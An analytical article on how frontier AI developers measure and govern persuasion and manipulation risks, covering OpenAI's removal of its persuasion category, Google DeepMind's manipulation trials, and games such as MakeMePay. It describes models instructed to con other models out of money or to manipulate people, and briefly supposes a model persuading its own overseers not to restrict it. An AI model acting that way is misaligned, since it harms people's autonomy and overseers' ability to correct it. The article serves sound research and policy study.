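# Human-participant persuasion and manipulation trials in frontier AI risk frameworks

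## Frontier safety frameworks and the trials that measure influence on people

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, which are rules for their own conduct. Each framework names capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and commits the developer to safeguards for any model that has them. In 2025, two leading developers made opposite decisions about whether to include the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had tracked persuasion as one of four risks since December 2023, but removed it in April from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

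Both companies have run experiments in which people talk to a model and researchers measure whether the participants' beliefs or behavior change. When a reporter asked what Google was doing about the new risk, a Google DeepMind representative pointed to a set of evaluations that includes human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

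The split is slightly less clear than those two dates suggest, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document issued in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation. It says that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. The Preparedness Framework may also change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

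### How a framework operates

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. The promise's strongest clause commits a company not to develop or deploy a model if nothing can keep the risk below the company's own threshold. Three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had frameworks by then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that all three had much the same structure.

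Frontier safety frameworks start with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one.

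That smallest set becomes the capability threshold, which Google DeepMind calls a Critical Capability Level (CCL). OpenAI uses two thresholds in each of its Tracked Categories, the areas it measures for every covered release. A model at the "High" threshold significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, and one at "Critical" opens an unprecedented route. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind likewise measures added harm against a baseline without generative AI. Because these thresholds concern what the model adds, the evidence for them has to include a measure of what would happen without it.

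The next stage is evaluation. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Its testers use a version that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would find ways around refusals. They still treat the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI can run slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. Google DeepMind runs what it calls early warning evaluations, and it conducts its trials with human participants at this stage. It also sets an alert threshold below each CCL to flag models that may reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

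Neither company relies on a score alone. At OpenAI, the results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee. At Google DeepMind, an alert does not by itself establish danger, but it leads to a closer review and a response plan. If the reviewers conclude that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include resetting the alert threshold. The company acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

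A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, closing abusive accounts, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. OpenAI requires these safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. Google DeepMind also asks for a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

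Finally, the developer publishes its results, usually in a system card or model card. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is a long, recent example. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it covers threat modeling, the CCL assessment and outside testing, then gives a conclusion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to publishing evaluations for each Tracked Category. After persuasion stopped being a Tracked Category, the framework no longer required OpenAI to measure it before a release or report the results.

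### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

The vocabulary of Google DeepMind's trials comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which a team largely from that company wrote two years earlier. The paper defines persuasion broadly as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which works by threats or other incentives that nobody could be expected to withstand.

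Persuasion in this wide sense includes honest argument. A model persuades rationally when it offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It manipulates when it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Manipulation can bypass conscious reasoning, or it can provoke a feeling that the person is aware of but that overrides their better judgment. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Someone who plays on a friend's guilt to get a favor may manipulate them without lying.

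El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to distinguish in practice. They describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. If the client starts exercising, it is hard to tell which kind of influence was responsible. Any trial that measures only whether people changed their minds has the same problem.

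The same paper distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from the way a person is influenced. Someone whose reasoning has been bypassed has lost some autonomy, even if the resulting choice turns out well. Outcome harm is any harm that follows from the changed belief or action. On this account, rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm, as when an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and the person develops an eating disorder. Manipulation always does process harm and may also do outcome harm. The paper concentrates on process harm, partly because outcomes depend so much on the user. For example, advice to count calories can help one user but endanger another who is already underweight.

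When Google DeepMind published its trials in March 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) drew the contrast more simply. It compared a model that gives you facts leading to a healthcare decision that improves your well-being with one that uses fear to push you into a decision that damages your health. This contrast builds the outcome into the definition, so it leaves out honest argument that ends in harm and trickery that happens to leave the victim better off, both of which the older scheme could describe.

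The distinction affects whether manipulation meets a safety framework's threshold. OpenAI measures harm in deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so process harm alone doesn't count. Manipulation would have to produce those outcomes on a very large scale to meet such a threshold.

### From recruitment to debriefing

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine trials with a total of 10,101 participants. The trials on public policy are a good example of how such a study is run.

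The researchers recruit participants through crowd-working platforms, where people do short online tasks for pay. Each participant rates their position on a policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assign them to one of two groups. One group chats for at least five exchanges with a model that has a hidden instruction to win them over to one side. The other group, the non-AI baseline, turns over six cards with written arguments that favor one side just as openly. Everyone then rates their position again.

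Participants give up nothing by changing a number on a scale, so the researchers also ask them to sign a petition and then to donate part of a promised bonus (three dollars, in the American version) to a civic group. Participants learn that the group does not exist during a debriefing, which consists of a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz.

The random draw is what permits a causal claim. Suppose participants chose for themselves whether to chat or to read. Curious and undecided people might prefer the chat, and they might have changed their minds anyway. Comparing each person's first and second rating would not cure this, because someone who has just spent time thinking about a policy may shift whatever they were looking at. With random assignment, the two groups should match on average in curiosity, in politics and in everything else, including traits that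 nobody thought to record, and any general drift affects both alike. If the groups then differ by more than chance would readily produce, the thing that the researchers varied is the natural explanation. (The reasoning weakens if many more people abandon the chat than abandon the cards, since the groups that remain may no longer match.)

The claim is also limited to the effect of talking to this model, under this instruction, instead of reading these cards. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that a study without a comparison condition cannot isolate what the model adds to what ordinary resources already provide. They write about people who use a model to do harm, but the same logic applies to people whom a model influences.

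### Reading an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues turn the ratings into yes-or-no results before comparing the groups. If a participant starts on the opposite side of 50 from the one the model or the cards argue for, they record whether the second rating crosses to the favored side, which they call a flip in belief. If the participant starts at 50 or already on the favored side, they record whether the belief grows stronger. This method discards some information, because even a large move from 10 to 45 does not count as a flip.

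In an invented example, 40 of 100 people who talk to a model change their minds, as do 25 of another 100 who read cards. The simplest summary is the difference, 15 percentage points, but Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios. The odds in each group are the number of people who changed their minds divided by the number who did not, which gives 40/60, or about 0.67, for the chat group and 25/75, or about 0.33, for the card group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.0. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chat and the cards changed minds at the same rate.

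In the example, an odds ratio of 2.0 means that 1.6 times as many people changed their minds (40 against 25), not twice as many. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this simpler kind of ratio for their own studies, so numbers from the two traditions cannot be compared directly.

An odds ratio also doesn't show how many people were affected. If 2 in 100 card readers changed their minds, a ratio of 2.0 would mean that about 4 in 100 did so after the chat, a gain of two percentage points. If half the card readers changed their minds, the same ratio would mean that about 67 in 100 did so after the chat. The ratio also depends on the quality of the cards, because better cards lower it even when the model is just as persuasive.

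Chance also affects the result. With only a hundred people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval around the invented result runs from roughly 1.1 to 3.7, which is compatible with almost no effect and with a very large one. With a thousand in each group and the same proportions, the interval narrows to about 1.7 to 2.4, which is one reason such trials recruit thousands of people.

### Efficacy and propensity

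Akbulut and colleagues measure a model's efficacy, which is how much it influences people relative to the comparison condition, and its propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. They use efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm and propensity as a proxy for process harm. Efficacy is an imperfect proxy because a changed opinion about a policy is not in itself an injury, and the researchers could not ethically inflict a real one. They call it "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have responded to a sound argument or to an appeal to fear, and the second rating looks the same in either case.

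The researchers measured propensity by having another language model search the transcripts of the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. When they instructed the model under test to use such tactics, 30.3 percent of its responses contained at least one. The figure was 8.8 percent when they gave it only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. On policy questions, both versions swayed more people than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions.

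They also looked at individual tactics and found that appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging another group of people was associated with more. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because the tactics weren't assigned at random. For example, a model may well use appeals to fear when a participant is already resisting.

A developer can estimate propensity from transcripts without recruiting anyone, and a second language model can simulate the user. Measuring efficacy requires human participants. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as an interaction between two parties that succeeds only if a person changes their view, so a test that scores only the model's words cannot detect success. A simulated user's reported change of mind is a prediction of how people would respond, and researchers still have to check it against real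 participants. Simulated users are an imperfect substitute even for measuring propensity, since manipulative tactics appeared more often in the synthetic conversations that Akbulut and colleagues generated than in the conversations with real participants.

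## OpenAI's persuasion studies, 2023 to early 2025

In December 2023, OpenAI began tracking persuasion as one of four risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The persuasion category covered both fixed texts and conversations, and included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

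OpenAI reasoned that highly persuasive material has usually been scarce because it takes a lot of human effort, as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast does. A model could produce any content up to its own level of skill with almost no human effort. OpenAI therefore defined its four levels by the kind of human persuasion that a model would make easy to produce.

### Four levels, from Low to Critical

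OpenAI rated a model Low if its content was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. Such articles are already common and have little effect, so OpenAI saw negligible harm in a model that could write more of them. A Medium model matched typical human persuasion, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. OpenAI compared such a model's effect on politics, marketing and scams to that of hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

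A model rated High would be as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. OpenAI gave no example of such an agent. A model rated Critical could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. OpenAI described this ability as a superhuman threat and a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

The step from Medium to High is very large. An experiment that compares a model with ordinary writers can help distinguish Low from Medium, but it can't show that a model has the influence of a national figure. OpenAI acknowledged its levels were speculative and expected to refine them.

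OpenAI rated each model with and without its safeguards. The company could not release a model that was still rated High with safeguards in place, and it could develop a model that was still rated Critical only to make it safer. A move from Low to Medium did not block release or development. A High rating would have delayed a release until better safeguards brought the model down to Medium, and OpenAI suggested that limiting access to trusted parties might be enough. A High rating without safeguards also required stronger security against theft.

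### The GPT-4o trials

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes two studies of whether the model could change people's political opinions, one using text and the other voice.

In the text study, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o could influence participants' views on abortion, the minimum wage and immigration, either through articles it had written or through a chat. OpenAI compared the effects with those of articles by professional writers. Overall, the AI material was no more persuasive than the human articles, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. The twelve probably come from combining the three topics, two political groups (liberals and conservatives) and the two AI formats.

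Those three results are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't explain what counted as doing better. If the AI material only needed a higher score, equally persuasive sources would each win about half the time, so three wins out of twelve would suggest the model was slightly weaker than the professionals. If each win had to be statistically significant, three would be more than chance would normally produce. OpenAI reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of participants for this study.

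The voice study had more than 3,800 participants, all from US states where three election forecasters agreed that the Senate race was safe for one party. Participants either listened to an audio clip or had a spoken conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a person. OpenAI measured the effect on hypothetical party preferences, and again a week later.

| Condition | Immediate effect | Effect after one week |
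|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a person | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| GPT-4o audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Human audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |

These values match the ratios in OpenAI's text, where GPT-4o's conversations had 65 percent of the effect of human ones and its clips had 78 percent. The effects had mostly disappeared after a week for both human speakers and the model. The small negative figure for GPT-4o's clips may be noise, but there is no way to tell without confidence intervals. At the end of the follow-up, OpenAI debriefed participants with clips arguing for the opposite side, to limit any lasting influence.

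OpenAI pre-registered the thresholds for its ratings, meaning it set them before the studies. Otherwise, a company about to release a product could look at the results first and then choose a standard that the model meets. The persuasion section of the card reports that the voice result was Low and that the text result "marginally" crossed into Medium, but it doesn't give the thresholds, so readers can't check either rating.

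The framework's definitions may explain the ratings. To reach Medium, a model only had to be comparable with typical human writers. GPT-4o's text was roughly as persuasive as professional articles, so a rating just inside Medium was reasonable even though it did not outperform them overall. Its spoken conversations had about two-thirds of the effect of conversations with a person, which OpenAI evidently considered too weak to be comparable. It is less clear why OpenAI also considered the clips too weak, since they had 78 percent of the effect of human ones.

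The Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o "borderline medium" for persuasion and Low for the other three categories. Because a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, persuasion alone made GPT-4o a Medium-risk model. This did not affect its release, since the framework allowed Medium models and a version with text output was already in use when the system card appeared.

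### Rating arguments from an online forum

OpenAI soon replaced these trials with other tests. In the system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model released in January 2025, OpenAI (2025) described four of them. They seem to come from the evaluation of an earlier model, o1, since three of the descriptions still name o1 as the model being tested. None measured a person's opinion before and after contact with a model.

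The first test used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with four million members. Someone posts an opinion, such as that guests should take off their shoes by default, and gives reasons for it. Other users try to change the poster's mind, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that succeeds. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, then had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators read each post with one reply, from a person or a model, and graded how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 grades.

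The final score is the probability that a randomly chosen model reply has a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between about 80 and 90 percent, which OpenAI describes as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. OpenAI would have considered a score well above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman.

A delta means that somebody reported changing their mind. OpenAI's test has no equivalent for the model's replies, because the evaluators had not posted the opinions and may never have held them. They judged whether an argument seemed persuasive, and people can admire an argument without accepting its conclusion. The percentile also doesn't show how large the model's advantage is. A model whose replies were always rated 4 against human replies rated 3 would get the same score as one whose replies were always rated 5 against human replies rated 1.

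The result also depends heavily on the human competition. GPT-4o did very well against Reddit users, but in the earlier trial it had not outperformed professional writers. (OpenAI was using a newer version of GPT-4o by then, so the model may have improved too.)

In the second test, people saw two short political messages by different models and chose the more persuasive one, as if reading both on social media. Both messages argued for the same side and came from the same prompt, which might call for sarcasm, disparagement or logical argument. The latest GPT-4o beat o3-mini, and o1 beat GPT-4o 53.3 percent of the time. The test ranks the models against one another, but it has no human comparison to connect the results to the framework's levels.

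OpenAI ran both tests on a nearly final version of o3-mini and judged that the results still applied to the version it released. It rated the model Medium, on the grounds that its arguments were about as persuasive as human writing on the same topics but no better than that of top human writers. It also warned that its tests might miss effects on people who used a model repeatedly over weeks or months.

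### MakeMePay and MakeMeSay

The other two tests were games between language models, with no human participants. In MakeMePay, one model played a con artist and GPT-4o played the target. OpenAI told the target that it had just received $100 and should use it rationally, and told the con artist to manipulate the target into paying. After 1,000 conversations, OpenAI calculated how often the con artist received any money and what share of the possible $100,000 it obtained.

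Models can rank differently on these two measures. A version of o3-mini without safety training obtained a payment in 79 percent of conversations but collected 9 percent of the money, or about $11 per payment. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* reports payments in 36 percent of conversations for deep research, a web-browsing tool built on an early version of the o3 model. Deep research collected 21 percent of the money, or about $58 per payment. In the card for GPT-4.5, a large general-purpose model, OpenAI (2025) reported payments in 57 percent of conversations. GPT-4.5 often asked for just two or three dollars, which made success more likely but brought in less money than deep research collected.

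In MakeMeSay, one model receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to get GPT-4o to say it without making GPT-4o suspicious. The first model isn't allowed to say the codeword first. At the end, OpenAI explains the game to GPT-4o and asks it to guess the codeword. The first model wins only if GPT-4o said the codeword during the conversation and can't identify it afterwards. OpenAI runs 32 games for each codeword and reports the share of wins.

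The version of o3-mini without safety training won 73 percent of the time, and OpenAI said that more intelligent models seemed to win more often. Deep research then won only 24 percent of the time, less than GPT-4o, although it was built on a more advanced model than o3-mini. Success in the game may therefore depend as much on a model's conversational style as on its general ability.

MakeMePay and MakeMeSay are easy to repeat, and using GPT-4o as the opponent each time makes the models' scores easier to compare. But GPT-4o has no money to lose, and because it is trained to be helpful, it may agree to a request that a person would find suspicious. MakeMeSay doesn't involve beliefs, since a player can say "crate" without changing their mind. OpenAI reported no comparison with human players in either game, so the scores don't show how often the same tactics would work on people. MakeMePay also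 partly measures whether a model is willing to play a con artist, and o3-mini obtained less money after its safety training.

The table shows how the evidence behind the ratings changed. It leaves out o1, which OpenAI rated Medium overall.

| Model and date of card | Persuasion rating | Evidence from people | MakeMePay: payments | MakeMeSay: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Borderline Medium | Changes in opinion | Not reported | Not reported |
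| o3-mini, January 2025 | Medium | Ratings of arguments and messages | 79% (without safety training) | 73% (without safety training) |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Medium | Ratings of arguments | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Medium | None | 57% | 72% |

By the time of GPT-4.5, the published evidence for a Medium rating came entirely from the two games. OpenAI labeled both "contextual", while in the o3-mini and deep research cards it used "indicator" for tests that it mapped to risk levels. Neither game could show whether GPT-4.5 was as persuasive as a typical op-ed, though the rating may well have been right, since earlier models had already reached Medium.

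OpenAI also considered how practical deep research would be for a propagandist. It noted that the tool was slow, expensive to run and rate-limited, so anyone planning a mass campaign would probably choose something cheaper. This fits the original framework, which was concerned with persuasion at almost no cost. In the same system card, OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach because real influence also depends on how content is personalized, distributed and repeated over time.

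### Effects on releases and safeguards

None of these ratings stopped a release, because every model was rated Medium or below. But OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards in response to the o-series models' growing capabilities and their Medium ratings, including the one for persuasion. It trained the models to refuse certain political persuasion tasks, increased its monitoring for persuasion risks, and investigated suspected influence operations. The system cards for deep research and GPT-4.5 list similar measures.

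These measures are harder to connect to a particular test. OpenAI doesn't name a score that led to a new safeguard, and the persuasion section of the GPT-4o card describes no safeguard added because of the borderline rating. The safeguards also didn't lower o3-mini's rating, which OpenAI kept at Medium "to err on the side of caution".

The evidence on how well the refusals worked combines results for political persuasion with those for extremism, self-harm and illicit advice. Outsiders who tried to get o3-mini to produce prohibited content on these subjects succeeded in an average of 3.6 percent of their attempts. OpenAI later built a deliberately difficult test covering the same subjects and reported that GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers only 51 percent of the time.

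In April 2025, the day after it removed persuasion from its framework, OpenAI (2025) released the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the revised framework. The card has no persuasion test or rating, and its list of safeguards no longer mentions persuasion or influence operations. The list covers only the risks that remained in the framework, so the omission doesn't show that the monitoring had stopped.

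## OpenAI's case for removing persuasion from its framework

OpenAI explained the removal in four sentences of its revised Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. Most of the passage describes what the company does about persuasion elsewhere. OpenAI's stated reason is that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI lists five criteria but doesn't say which of them persuasion fails.

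### Why OpenAI wanted a narrow framework

Each Tracked Category commits OpenAI to testing every covered release and preparing safeguards. If OpenAI did this for every harm a chatbot might cause, it would either delay releases over fairly minor problems or stop taking its own thresholds seriously. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. Removing persuasion therefore didn't imply that OpenAI considered it harmless.

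The revision also cut the four risk levels to two, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. That explanation is hard to reconcile with its statement a few months earlier that the o-series models' Medium ratings were a reason for stronger safeguards. No model had scored above Medium for persuasion, so none would have reached either remaining level even if the category had stayed.

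OpenAI also argues that many persuasion problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It doesn't elaborate, but the likely reasoning is that holding back a release would do less to prevent propaganda than to prevent a biological attack. A novice trying to make a biological weapon may fail without one piece of help, so a developer can prevent the attack by withholding it. A propagandist who can't use one model can use another or hire writers, and the results reach the public through social networks and political parties that the developer doesn't control. Rival models also weaken the case for withholding biological help, but OpenAI's response there is to keep the category and adjust its safeguards if necessary.

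### Applying the five criteria

A risk can become a Tracked Category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI's conclusion therefore holds if persuasion fails any one of these five criteria.

Severity is the criterion that persuasion most plausibly fails. It requires a plausible threat model that ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or in hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A manipulated election can harm a country badly without killing anyone, and there is no obvious way to put a dollar value on that harm. Persuasion would need further steps to reach the threshold, such as the election's winner starting a war, or a rumor stopping people from taking a vaccine during an epidemic. Each step depends on the decisions of many other people, and OpenAI could reasonably consider the chain too speculative to plan around.

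Yet OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because a sudden acceleration in AI research could produce new capabilities and risks faster than the company can oversee them. That path to harm is also indirect, since the harm would come from what the new systems did or helped people to do. If persuasion is excluded because its harms aren't severe enough, the later steps must be less likely or less damaging than those that follow faster research, and OpenAI hasn't published an analysis that shows this.

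The requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable gives OpenAI another good argument. People must feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm must be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Changes of opinion often fade. In OpenAI's own voice study, most of the effect had gone after a week. Opponents can answer a false claim, and voters can usually remove a government at the next election. (Some consequences do outlast the belief that caused them, a war being the clearest case.)

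This reasoning holds only if people notice the harm and want to undo it. A sufficiently persuasive model could prevent that, because the people it had convinced would see nothing to correct. They might include the officials who could restrict the model or the employees who could withdraw it. A model at the Critical level of the 2023 framework could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and it is difficult to see what a society could do about it once it was in wide use.

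The best reply is that OpenAI had measured nothing close to this. A model about as persuasive as an op-ed leaves many people unconvinced and able to object. So the criterion is a good reason to exclude the persuasion OpenAI had found in its models, but a poor reason to exclude the kind it had originally feared. OpenAI wrote the framework to prepare for capabilities that models don't have yet, and it accepts in a footnote that some safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened.

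Persuasion may also fail OpenAI's measurability criterion, which requires tests for capabilities that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. The results of OpenAI's earlier persuasion trials, ratings and games cannot be converted into a probability of mass casualties. Biology tests have a similar gap, since a model can answer questions about laboratory work without anyone building a weapon, but those questions at least correspond to the stages of building and using one, from the first idea to the release of the agent.

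The other two criteria, "net new" and "plausible", do little to support OpenAI's case. A risk is "net new" if nobody could bring about the outcome without frontier AI, for instance with the tools of 2021. Old harms such as propaganda and fraud can still qualify, because OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible on a new scale, for a new kind of actor or at a new cost. The low cost of AI persuasion was what worried OpenAI in 2023. To be "plausible", a risk needs only an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. OpenAI had hinted at one itself when it called Critical persuasion a weapon for controlling nation-states.

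### No place among the Research Categories

The revised framework also introduced Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. The categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. They do not include persuasion. OpenAI promised to develop threat models for these areas, improve the science of measuring them, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible.

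Persuasion's absence from the Research Categories makes some explanations of its removal less likely. If OpenAI had removed persuasion because it couldn't measure it well enough, a Research Category would have been the obvious place for it, since these categories are partly meant to improve measurement. A potentially severe harm that is slow or reversible would also qualify for one. OpenAI must therefore have thought that persuasion was unlikely even to contribute to severe harm, or have decided for some other reason not to study it under this framework. Under the rules, OpenAI "may decide" to monitor a capability that presents a real risk, but it doesn't have to.

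OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons out of the Tracked Categories, but it kept them as a Research Category, while it removed persuasion from the framework altogether with much less explanation. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material is hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

OpenAI kept parts of the old persuasion category. Its definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering where an attack requires it, and its definition of undermining safeguards includes deception. Both concern a model that deceives people while doing something else, such as carrying out a cyberattack or evading oversight, rather than a change in what the public believes.

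### What OpenAI relies on instead

OpenAI now deals with persuasion mainly through rules about how people may use its products. It says the Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. Its policies also limit the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. The framework's change log describes this limit as a prohibition, while the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses the looser word "restricting". Investigators look for misuse, including influence operations, and OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being.

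The company also supports content provenance, which means attaching to a piece of media a record of its origin. OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops a technical standard for these records, and it worked with lawmakers on provenance bills in Florida and California. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June still had a heading for provenance and deepfakes.

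These measures have an advantage over a capability threshold because they can apply to every model and respond to how people use it. But most of them are not new. While persuasion was a Tracked Category, OpenAI was already training its models to refuse some political persuasion tasks and investigating influence operations. The revision dropped the requirement to measure persuasion but kept these protections. None of them requires OpenAI to find out, before a release, whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one.

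A record of origin can also help a viewer who might mistake a fabricated video for a real one, but it gives no new information to someone chatting with ChatGPT, who already knows that the arguments come from an AI system.

### The critics and their best answers

The day after the revision, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that researchers were divided. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, was cautious, suggesting that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a problem for society and regulators or fold it into its usage rules. Krishna said the political consequences remained to be seen because AI's persuasive abilities in politics were "still a contested issue". That uncertainty is a fair reason not to block releases over persuasion, but also a reason to keep measuring it.

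Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other institutes, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion might be an existential danger to particular people, such as children, those who know little about AI, or those who live under authoritarian governments. One reply is that a framework for mass harm is the wrong tool for this, and that vulnerable groups need protections designed for them. OpenAI does some of this work. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of how the model treats users under 18, with emotional reliance as one of the six subjects. But those tests score the model's responses rather than their effect on young people, and they don't help adults who are exposed to their own government's propaganda.

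Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-made deception, called the downgrade a mistake given the increasing persuasive power of language models, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue. But persuasive power is not a harm in itself. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and a model that is good at this would also do well in a persuasion trial. The reply works against a worry about persuasive power alone. It is less reassuring if the worry is that somebody else will choose what the model argues for. (The suspicion about revenue may or may not be right, but it has no bearing on whether persuasion meets the criteria.)

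Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies lowered the priority of certain risks just as their models were getting closer to them. OpenAI's forum test gives this concern some support, since its models' replies had scored close to the level it would have called superhuman. But a High rating required national influence, which is far more than beating forum users, so the models were probably still a long way from that threshold. A company should also be free to drop a category that it thinks it chose badly. Bogen's concern would be easier to dismiss if OpenAI had published its reasoning for dropping persuasion.

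The best defense in the article came from an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI. The researcher thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before a release and its risk is more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk of a model helping with a chemical attack or a cyberattack. This argument is better than OpenAI's own because it gives reasons specific to persuasion, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI ruled out a Research Category.

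Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also supports the removal, although Stein-Perlman considers OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety. Stein-Perlman found the new structure more sensible and clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and wrote in a footnote that dropping persuasion "seems right to me". The footnote expresses some worry about models that manipulate and deceive, but less about their ability to change people's views, which OpenAI had focused on. If that is correct, OpenAI had been tracking the less dangerous of the two abilities and lost little by stopping. But OpenAI didn't replace the old trials with a test of whether its models can manipulate ordinary users.

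Stein-Perlman also doubts that the framework binds OpenAI much. Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but OpenAI never specifies how much assurance is sufficient. On this view, removing persuasion from the framework reduced protection less than the critics supposed, and the main loss was the published test results.

Stein-Perlman also argues that a developer that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it, and that small-scale biological or cyber misuse will probably come to light before anything larger happens. This argument could extend to persuasion, but it is weaker there because someone manipulated by a model may never realize it and so has no reason to complain, whereas the victim of a cyberattack usually finds out eventually.

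### Harmful manipulation returns in May 2026

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the new document applied relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations. The new framework covers the four risks that the European Union's code of practice singles out: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

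This covers much of what the persuasion category used to cover, but less formally. For each of the other three risks, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" because it considers manipulation a new area of systemic risk. That description is odd, since OpenAI had already rated several models for persuasion.

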